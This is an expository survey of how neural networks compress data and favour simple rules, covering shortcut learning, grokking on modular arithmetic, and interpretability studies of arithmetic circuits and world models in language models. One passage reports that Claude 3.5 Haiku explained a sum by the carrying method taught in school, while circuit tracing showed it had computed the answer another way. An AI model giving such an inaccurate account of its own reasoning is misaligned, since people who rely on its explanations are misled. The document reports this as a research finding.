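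Conklin and colleagues measured what representations of running text retain about neighbouring tokens, while Shani and colleagues measured how tightly the vectors for single words and short phrases cluster. A model can be good at discarding what it doesn't need to predict text and still lose distinctions that matter to people. For example, knowing that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin may be of little use for predicting the next word. The results are therefore compatible, and the weak typicality correlations are stronger evidence of lost detail than the efficiency scores are. Whether this lost detail makes language models less flexible or less robust remains untested.

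### Compression of states and of parameters

Compression can also mean that differences between networks disappear from their representations. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, distinguish this parameter-space compression from state-space compression, in which a representation summarises the activity of many units within one network. They compared the two in a network of 500 units with fixed random connections. Training changed only a small layer that condensed the units' activity into ten numbers, which the network used to predict the next step of a chaotic system.

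The measure of state-space compression is how well the condensed representation predicts its own next state, minus the sum of how well each individual unit predicts that state. Information that appears in many units is therefore subtracted repeatedly. A correction removes only part of this double-counting, and the result stayed below zero throughout, so only its changes are informative.

For parameter-space compression, they trained networks with 100 combinations of settings, such as the strength of the connections, and calculated

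1 − (information about the settings in the trained representation) / (information about the settings in the units' activity)

A value of 1 means that the representation does not reveal which settings produced it. It does not mean that the networks have fewer parameters or shorter descriptions. Rajpal and Goodman point out that it also does not measure the robustness of any single network.

Parameter-space compression rose from 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there by about epoch 8. State-space compression fell until about epoch 10, then rose, reaching the halfway point of that rise only around epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman also trained networks on scrambled targets, so there was no sequence to learn. Parameter-space compression still rose to about 0.85, but state-space compression fell and never recovered. In this small network, the later rise in state-space compression happened only when there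 was a pattern to learn, while much of the parameter-space compression happened regardless.

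## Why do networks learn crude rules first, and when do exact rules replace them?

A learner that minimised description length would start with crude rules and replace them with better ones as it got more data. Simple arithmetic shows when it would switch. Suppose every example has a yes-or-no label and both answers are equally common, so that listing a label takes 1 bit. A crude rule takes 20 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, as a rule does if it is right 89% of the time. A better rule takes 520 bits to state and leaves 0.1 bits per example, which corresponds to being right 98.7% of the time. For n examples, the total lengths are

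crude rule: 20 + 0.5n bits

better rule: 520 + 0.1n bits

The better rule takes 500 more bits to state than the crude one but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it takes fewer bits in total only beyond 500 / 0.4 = 1,250 examples. With fewer than 40 examples, listing the labels takes fewer bits than using either rule.

| Examples | Bits to list the labels | Bits with the crude rule | Bits with the better rule |
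|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 522 |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 530 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 645 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,020 | 1,520 |

The same division works for any two rules:

switching point = extra bits to state the better rule / bits it saves per example

If the crude rule left 0.6 bits per example instead of 0.5, the switch would come at 1,000 examples. If instead the better rule took 1,020 bits to state, the switch would come at 2,500 examples. If both rules fit the data equally well, the better rule would save no bits per example, so the switch would never come.

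### A test with coloured digits

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used this calculation to build a theory of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. To test the theory, they trained small networks to classify handwritten digits from EMNIST, a standard collection, as either at least 5 or less than 5. The pictures came from two simulated environments. In one, red meant "5 or more" and green meant "less than 5", and in the other the meanings were reversed.

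In the first experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The digit's shape always gave the right answer. If a rule for reading shapes took 2,000 bits more to state than a rule for reading colours (a figure invented for illustration), the switch from colour to shape would come at about 2,500 examples.

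In the second experiment, the most accurate rule was also the least dependable. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. They drew equally from both environments, which made colour useless on its own. They also added a watermark to each picture, a column of 32 pixels showing one of 50 random patterns specific to its environment. The watermark identified the environment, which together with colour determined the label exactly. But to use the watermarks, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. On pictures with unfamiliar watermarks, such a network would do no better than chance, while one that used shape would still be right 85% of the time.

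To predict the switches, the researchers needed the description length of each rule. They trained networks on pictures in which they had shuffled all but one feature, and used the regret of the prequential code as the length. They used these networks' loss on unshuffled pictures as the number of bits left per example. They then trained new networks on unshuffled data sets of many sizes. To find which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell.

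Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable cue, and kept using shape for longer when the set of watermarks was larger. However, the networks switched gradually, while the calculation predicts a sudden jump. Marty and colleagues attribute the difference to hybrid rules that use some of each feature, which their calculation leaves out.

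More data therefore had two opposite effects on robustness to a change of distribution. In the first experiment, it helped by making networks give up an unreliable shortcut. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, and further data made the networks switch to the more accurate but more fragile rule. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting training data can sometimes protect robustness. Choosing the limit is hard in practice because it requires knowing which features are dependable and how hard each is to learn. Their theory also supports the more practical measure of collecting data from more varied environments, so that a dependable rule saves more bits per example and takes over sooner.

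The high correlation is good evidence that the balance between the two costs matters, but it doesn't show that networks minimise description length in general. The prequential code measures how quickly a network of the same kind learns a feature by itself, so the experiments show that this speed predicts which feature a network relies on when several are available. They also cover only one artificial task and one type of small network, with features that the researchers could separate cleanly. In natural photographs, features overlap and most only partly predict the label.

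### Shortcuts that more data does not remove

Well before this theory, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described networks' preference for crude rules. It used the name "shortcuts" for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A standard test draws new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it can't expose a rule that works only on that distribution. One network seemed to recognise cows but failed when they stood on a beach, because it had relied on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

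Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, location or the number of white pixels. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because nothing in them showed that shape was the intended rule.

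In real data, the shortcut usually fails on some examples, and the rarer these exceptions are, the longer it lasts. Suppose again that the exact rule takes 2,000 more bits to state and leaves no error. It gives the shorter total description after about 4,300 examples if 10% of them break the shortcut, about 25,000 if 1% do, and about 175,000 if 0.1% do. A few hundred images of cows on beaches could do more to replace the shortcut than a million further images of cows on grass. This fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that even very large data sets contain shortcuts, because they keep many of the biases of smaller ones.

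Which rule is simple also depends on the network. The network that learned location was fully connected, so it had separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reported an extreme form of the bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They built data sets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but some features were simpler to use. A single threshold on a simple feature separated the classes, while the classes alternated in several bands along a complex one. They gave networks one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Performance stayed perfect when they randomised all 249 complex features, but fell to chance when they randomised the simple one. A network that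 used many features would have been more robust to perturbed inputs, because the other features could have compensated for a corrupted one.

Description length predicts this result, because the simple feature alone leaves no error and a second would lengthen the rule without saving any bits on the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial data because separate features are hard to define in natural images. They propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias and establish that it occurs in networks with a single hidden layer.

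### When a learned feature starves the others

Gradient descent offers another explanation for these results, one that doesn't involve description length. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Under log loss, an example pushes on the network's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For two equally likely labels, p starts at 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised it to 0.99, the push is 50 times weaker. The same examples may contain other useful features, but they now do little to make the network learn them.

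*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in a model where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues illustrated it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) by training a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line just sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It still did not learn the curve with longer training, other regularisation methods, another optimiser or other architectures.

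Gradient starvation and description length lead to the same predictions for most shortcuts. Each example that breaks a shortcut produces a large gradient, because the network gives its correct label a low probability, but if such examples are rare, their combined effect is small. Both accounts therefore predict that the network will learn the exact rule later when exceptions are rare. Their predictions differ for rules that are short but hard to find.

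Parity functions are the standard example of a short rule that is hard to learn. In a typical setup, each random string of 100 bits is labeled by whether the number of 1s at ten secret positions is odd. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions, so naming them takes 44 bits. The rule predicts every label, so it is shorter than a list of the labels after about 44 examples, ignoring the few bits needed to specify that it is a parity rule. But a network can't learn it piece by piece. The bits at any nine of the ten positions give no information about the label, so a learner that has found nine still does no better than guessing. The gradient gives almost no indication of which positions matter, and the computation needed for training grows rapidly with the number of secret positions.

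The difficulty comes from the learning method as well as the task. If every label is correct, solving linear equations modulo 2 reveals the positions from little more than 100 examples. A network can find them more easily if the label depends partly on smaller groups of the same positions, because it can then learn a few at a time. Without those smaller groups, a network with enough weights will memorise the training labels, although a 44-bit rule would account for all of them.

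### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Networks can learn some short rules only after long training. In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new examples correctly. The best-studied case is addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

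In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. A program that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more fits on one line. The model's dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest of the capacity estimates for memorising, it could have stored the full table twice, so limited capacity did not force it to learn the rule.

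The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then worked out which algorithm it had learned. It has three steps:

1. The network represents each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Adding 113 to a brings it back to the same position, so the circle takes care of the clock arithmetic.

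2. It adds the two angles using the school identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network instead used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at another. Specifying which five of the 56 possible frequencies to use takes 22 bits. The rest of the rule is the same for every pair of numbers.

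Several checks support this reading. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with that sum, the loss on test pairs fell by about 80%. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the network's remaining other activity was slightly harmful.

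They also used the five frequencies to track how the rule developed. Memorised answers spread over many frequencies, so removing just those five leaves them mostly intact. The loss on training pairs after this removal therefore measures how much the network still relies on memorisation. The loss with only those five frequencies kept measures how well the general rule works by itself.

| Epochs | What changed inside the network | Performance on unseen pairs |
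|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general rule developed and took over more of the work | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Rose to nearly perfect |

The jump in test accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual change. Memorising took 1,400 epochs. Learning an exact rule took several times as many, and so required more computation, although the rule has by far the shorter description.

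### Why memorised answers fade

The network already had almost no training loss after it had memorised the answers, so something else must have driven it towards the general rule. Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this into a theory. With weight decay, training minimises

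log loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even a network that gets every training pair right can lower its log loss by becoming more confident. To do so, it must raise the score of the correct answer, which usually takes larger weights, and weight decay penalises these. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Training can then lower the total by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even if both give perfect answers on the training data.

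The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. The general circuit handles each new training pair unchanged, so its efficiency stays the same. The memorising circuit has to store each new pair separately, so it needs larger weights for the same confidence. The two are equally efficient at some critical data set size, and weight decay favours memorisation below that size and the general rule above it. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a simplified simulation, test performance improved from the start when both circuits developed equally fast, and never improved when the memorising circuit was more efficient.

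Varma and colleagues tested the central assumption on modular addition. They trained some networks on random labels so that they could only memorise. As the data set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the size of the weights in networks with the general circuit did not depend on the amount of data. Results for both kinds of network varied a good deal between runs with different starting weights.

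The theory predicted that a network can replace an exact rule with memorised answers if training continues on too little data, an effect the researchers called ungrokking. To test this, they took networks that had learned the exact rule from all the pairs and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Every remaining example was consistent with the rule, and the networks already answered all of them correctly. Yet when the remaining set was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The threshold was sharp and, as predicted, did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The researchers found the same effect on other tasks.

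Near the critical size, a network might also mix both circuits and stop at middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. Semi-grokking was hard to produce, because the critical size varies between runs and grokking takes far longer as the data set shrinks. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly stopped partway, one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have done so with more training. The evidence for ungrokking is much stronger than the evidence for semi-grokking.

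The critical size also shows how far a network is from an ideal compressor. If the one-line program for modular addition takes 500 bits, it is shorter than a list of answers once there are more than 73 pairs, and an ideal compressor would prefer it from then on. In these runs, the networks needed well over ten times as many pairs before they grokked. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and a rule that is short as a program may still need them.

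Varma and colleagues acknowledge that weight decay does not fully explain grokking, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is then slower and often much harder to produce. They suspect that gradient descent has other built-in biases that also favour the general circuit. This may be right, but their experiments do not test it.

### Complexity rises, then falls

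A network with small weights can still take many bits to describe. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of bits a weight can hold as log₂(λ/δ), where the weight can take values up to λ in steps of δ. A weight between 0 and 1 with steps of 1/256 holds 8 bits. Halving its range saves only one bit, so weight decay can shrink a weight a lot and still leave much of its information in the fine detail.

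DeMoss and colleagues therefore measured the description length of the network itself. Most of what the raw weights contain is noise from their random starting values and from training, so compressing them directly didn't work. Instead, they rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, keeping the change in loss below a fixed limit. They then compressed what was left with bzip2, a program similar to gzip. This is lossy compression of the model, with distortion measured by the change in loss. The compressed networks were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

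Researchers trained networks to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. With suitable regularisation, the networks' compressed size rose while they memorised the training data and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. Adding noise to the weights during training and penalising the number of independent directions that each matrix uses made the networks more compressible than weight decay alone did.

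These measurements support the idea that the late rule is more compact inside the network as well as on paper. But they give only upper limits on description length, since a better compressor might find a shorter description at any stage. The fall in description length also depended on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, it disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay. Even the shortest descriptions were too long to yield a useful mathematical guarantee about errors on new data. The rise and fall fits the theory that shorter models generalise better, but it doesn't by itself explain why these networks reached almost perfect accuracy.

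### One exact rule, several circuits

Later studies found similar rules in other settings, though the circuits differ in size. The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer Transformers used only a few frequencies, while simple networks without attention used every one available. For addition modulo 113, using every frequency would mean 56 instead of five. Changes to the training settings could also lead to different circuits. So even when gradient descent finds an exact rule, it doesn't always find the shortest version.

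A rule can also look complicated only because researchers describe it in unsuitable terms. Networks that multiplied numbers modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the method of analysis. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network had learned to multiply by adding exponents, so when the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent instead of by size, its representation consisted of a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

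Grokking also occurs in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a model to add numbers shown as pictures and produce a picture of the answer. In the simplest version, where each number always had the same picture, the model turned the pictures into periodic features and combined them with the same trigonometric identities. The algorithm therefore doesn't require the numbers to be given as symbols.

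If networks take a long time to find the rule, a better starting design might shorten the search. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes two designs for modular arithmetic. One restricts the geometry of the network's representations, and the other forces the network to combine the two inputs regardless of their order. Both remove some of the freedom that a network could use to memorise, and the researchers expected this to let it skip the long memorisation phase. Such designs replace some of the training with human knowledge, because the designer must already know what kind of rule to look for.

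### A circuit's size and its efficiency

Grokking is easier to understand if one distinguishes a circuit's size from its efficiency, defined here as the number of bits it saves on the training data per bit of storage. A memorised answer takes about 6.8 bits to store and saves 6.8 bits on one pair, so its efficiency is 1. Suppose the general circuit takes 5,000 bits to store and saves 6.8 bits on every training pair.

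| Training pairs | Bits saved by the general circuit | Its efficiency | Efficiency of a memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,400 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 10,200 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 3,830 (30% of all pairs) | 26,100 | 5.2 | 1 |

The general circuit is far larger than any one memorised answer, but it is more efficient than memorising once there are about 730 pairs. Its size helps to explain why it develops late, since a network can add memorised answers one at a time. Its efficiency explains why it replaces them once weight decay penalises large weights. By the same reasoning, gradually adding noise to a trained network or reducing its capacity should remove memorised answers first. Efficiency makes no difference, however, if training never finds the circuit, as with parity, where a 44-bit rule accounts for thousands of labels.

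On this view, memorisation and general rules are two ends of a range. In English, adding -s gives the plural of most nouns, changing -f to -ves works for a few dozen, and "children" is the plural of a single word. Storing "children" as a separate entry is a kind of memorisation, even though the entry is correct and useful in new texts. Comparing accuracy on training and test data would not reveal this memorisation, because common exceptions appear in both. A learner with limited capacity should keep the -s rule and drop rare exceptions first, much as pruned networks lost accuracy on rare diseases in the X-ray experiments.

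Modular addition is unusual because the network's circuits fall into two groups, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with almost nothing in between. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp jump in accuracy to this gap. They expect more realistic tasks, such as predicting text, to involve many circuits that vary widely in size, efficiency and learning speed. In such tasks, better rules may replace crude ones a few at a time.

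## Do large models compute by exact rules or by many heuristics?

The small networks that learned addition modulo 113 were trained only on that task. A language model must learn addition along with everything else that helps it predict text, and sums make up little of that text. It may therefore never learn a single exact rule for addition, and could instead rely on many heuristics, simple rules that each cover some inputs or determine part of an answer. Because both kinds of solution can give the same answers on common inputs, researchers distinguish them by tracing the computation inside a model or testing it in unusual situations.

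### Adding with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters solve short problems such as 226 − 68. Every number was a single token. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. They repeated this for every part and found a circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve.

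The answer emerged in the later layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as being even. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to types like these.

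Several such rules can together produce an answer that no single rule gives. If there are 1,000 possible answers, a rule that places the result between 150 and 180 supplies about 5 bits of information, and a rule that the result ends in 8 supplies another 3.3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules, and a third rule with a narrower range can pick out the right one.

To check that the model used these rules, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fitted that type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The model still got many of them right because other rules supported the same answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they also chose neurons to suit each problem, and switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

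This held at every stage of Pythia's training examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of the late replacement seen in grokking. Llama 3 had more relevant neurons, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause its errors. Together, however, the neurons for the problems it got wrong gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

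The classification depends on human judgement, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the types themselves and assigned a neuron to a type if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. The same neurons might also fit a very different description.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offered such a description, and two of their three models were the same as in the earlier study. They found that the models represent a number a approximately by nine quantities:

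a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first places the number on a line, and each of the four pairs places it on a circle, like a clock with T hours. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on every clock, much as the small networks did for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the clocks read as follows.

| Hours on the clock | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
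|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

With perfect precision, the 100-hour clock alone would give 95. In a noisy network, 95 is easy to confuse with 94 or 96, because each is only 3.6° away on that clock. The 10-hour clock separates those numbers clearly but puts 95 and 85 at the same position. The line helps distinguish 95 from 195.

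Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, uses this representation. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the activity for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-part helix approximation raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial approximation raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as removing the number's whole representation.

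They also found that parts of GPT-J's layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the middle layers use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation.

The method is exact in theory, but the models carry it out imperfectly. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 98.0%, and all three were less accurate with larger numbers. The helix also explained less about some other operations. For multiplication by 1.5, it restored 5.16 of a possible 7.86 points, fewer than a general-purpose summary of the model's activity did.

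The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the helix describes how the model represents numbers and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance that the actual inputs gave. A neuron that responds to such a sum only above some threshold can look like a detector for a range of results or for a last digit.

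### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the layers that contain them. The substitute consists of features, units that are usually inactive and often correspond to one recognisable property. For the problem 36 + 59, the main steps were these:

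1. At each number, features represent the number itself, its last digit and its approximate size.

2. At the equals sign, other features represent what to add, such as "something ending in 9" or "something near 57".

3. Lookup-table features combine the two numbers. On the exact path, one responds to last digits of 6 and 9. On the rough path, another responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60.

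4. The exact path activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The rough path activates one for sums near 92.

5. The last layers combine these results, with help from a path of intermediate precision. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Unlike the method taught in school, this method has no step for carrying the 1, because the rough estimate already accounts for it. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is good enough to select 95 among the numbers ending in 5. The method also saves storage, since a table for last digits needs 100 entries, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000.

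The lookup features follow from how each unit works: it adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single unit received the two numbers separately and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers, so the unit's total input across both problems is the same. The unit must therefore also be active for at least one of them, although neither equals 5. A unit that is active for every pair that adds up to 5, and for no others, needs an intermediate step.

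Because the substitute might work differently from the model, Ameisen and colleagues checked the trace by changing activity inside Haiku. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the exact path but left the rough one mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. These results are better evidence that there are two paths than of exactly how each one works.

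In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had found the answer. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed no such procedure, so the explanation evidently imitated how people explain sums.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary arithmetic problems. In one case, Haiku had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had learned a small exact rule that it could reuse in very different texts, which a memorised list of sums would not allow.

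These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, the trace shows why this section's question has no simple answer. The model combines a last-digit table, which is an exact rule for part of the task, with a crude estimate of the sum, and together they can give the right answer to every two-digit sum. They would not extend to 20-digit numbers, because the estimate would still have to come within 5 of the true sum.

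### Good directions from an incoherent map

Navigating a city, like doing arithmetic, has a known exact rule against which to compare a model, in this case the street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The start and end points came from real rides, and the researchers generated the routes between them. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

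The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time. Those that planned routes usually found the shortest one, and the taxi's location seemed to be readable from their internal activity. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the networks' directions implied, it looked little like Manhattan. It contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. When detours forced a taxi off its intended route, their ability to plan broke down.

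High accuracy on single turns can hide such faults. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full, even though it keeps no information about the board.

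They therefore test longer continuations in two ways. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should identify the continuations possible from only one of them. An exact map is thus an abstraction that keeps the taxi's location and discards the route it took. A network that fails the first test has kept details of the route, so an unusual route can lead to wrong directions.

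Lack of space probably doesn't explain these failures. Storing a street takes about 24 bits for its two ends and a few more for its direction. Without distances, the whole map fits into fewer than 300,000 bits, which a network of 300,000 parameters could store at 1 bit per parameter. But finding the shortest route takes further computation, and learning common routes may be easier for a network that has to produce each turn in one pass through its layers. The experiments did not test this explanation.

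### Good orbits without a law of force

The seventeenth-century astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those orbits and also applied to new problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws, choosing orbits that resembled those of known planets around other stars. The Transformer received the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, in sequences of 1,000 observations, and learned to predict the next ones. It predicted trajectories accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the strength of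 that force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predicted forces were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The result made no physical sense, and different slices of the data gave different laws.

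This is less surprising given what the network had to predict. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet kept to a regular ellipse. Kepler's geometry predicts such orbits almost perfectly, so adding a law of force would save hardly any bits. The calculation for crude and better rules therefore gives no point at which the network would switch to the law of force, however many orbits it sees. A planet's mass also has little effect on its path when the sun is far heavier, so the trajectories contain little information about the planet's mass in Newton's formula. That weakens the test of the force's strength but not of its direction, which is always towards the sun.

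The researchers also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It repeatedly takes a trained network and trains it further on a small new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position on a game board. After each round, the test checks whether the network gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, and whether it gives different answers often enough to inputs with different states. A network that gives every input the same answer would pass the first check but fail the second. Networks that did better on the probe also did better on other new tasks that depended on the true state, so the probe measures something close to robustness to a change of task.

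A network with a low score may still represent the state, but in a form that a little further training does not pick up. Vafa and colleagues studied behaviour because people use such models by adapting them to new tasks, where information that a model does not use is of little help.

### What Othello networks represent

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and simple classifiers could recover the positions of the discs from its internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed as expected. This is good evidence that the network computes the state of the board and uses it to predict moves.

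Other results suggest a less coherent model. Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on artificially generated games with one trained on championship games. The first handled unexpected legal moves, but the second failed. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover only a small part of the possible positions. As in the experiments with coloured digits, more varied data seems to favour the more dependable rule.

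The later study of inductive bias found that Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can allow the same moves but have different discs on many squares. This difference is irrelevant to predicting the next move, but it matters for a new task such as counting discs. Nikankin and colleagues also cite an analysis in which an Othello network found legal moves by combining many heuristics. This finding is compatible with Li's results, because many separate rules could jointly compute the state of each square.

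### Two positions that overlap

Some interpretability researchers conclude that a neural network is only a large collection of heuristics, in which each layer's heuristics take the previous layer's outputs as input. If so, people could understand a model by identifying its heuristics one at a time, without looking for a single overall algorithm.

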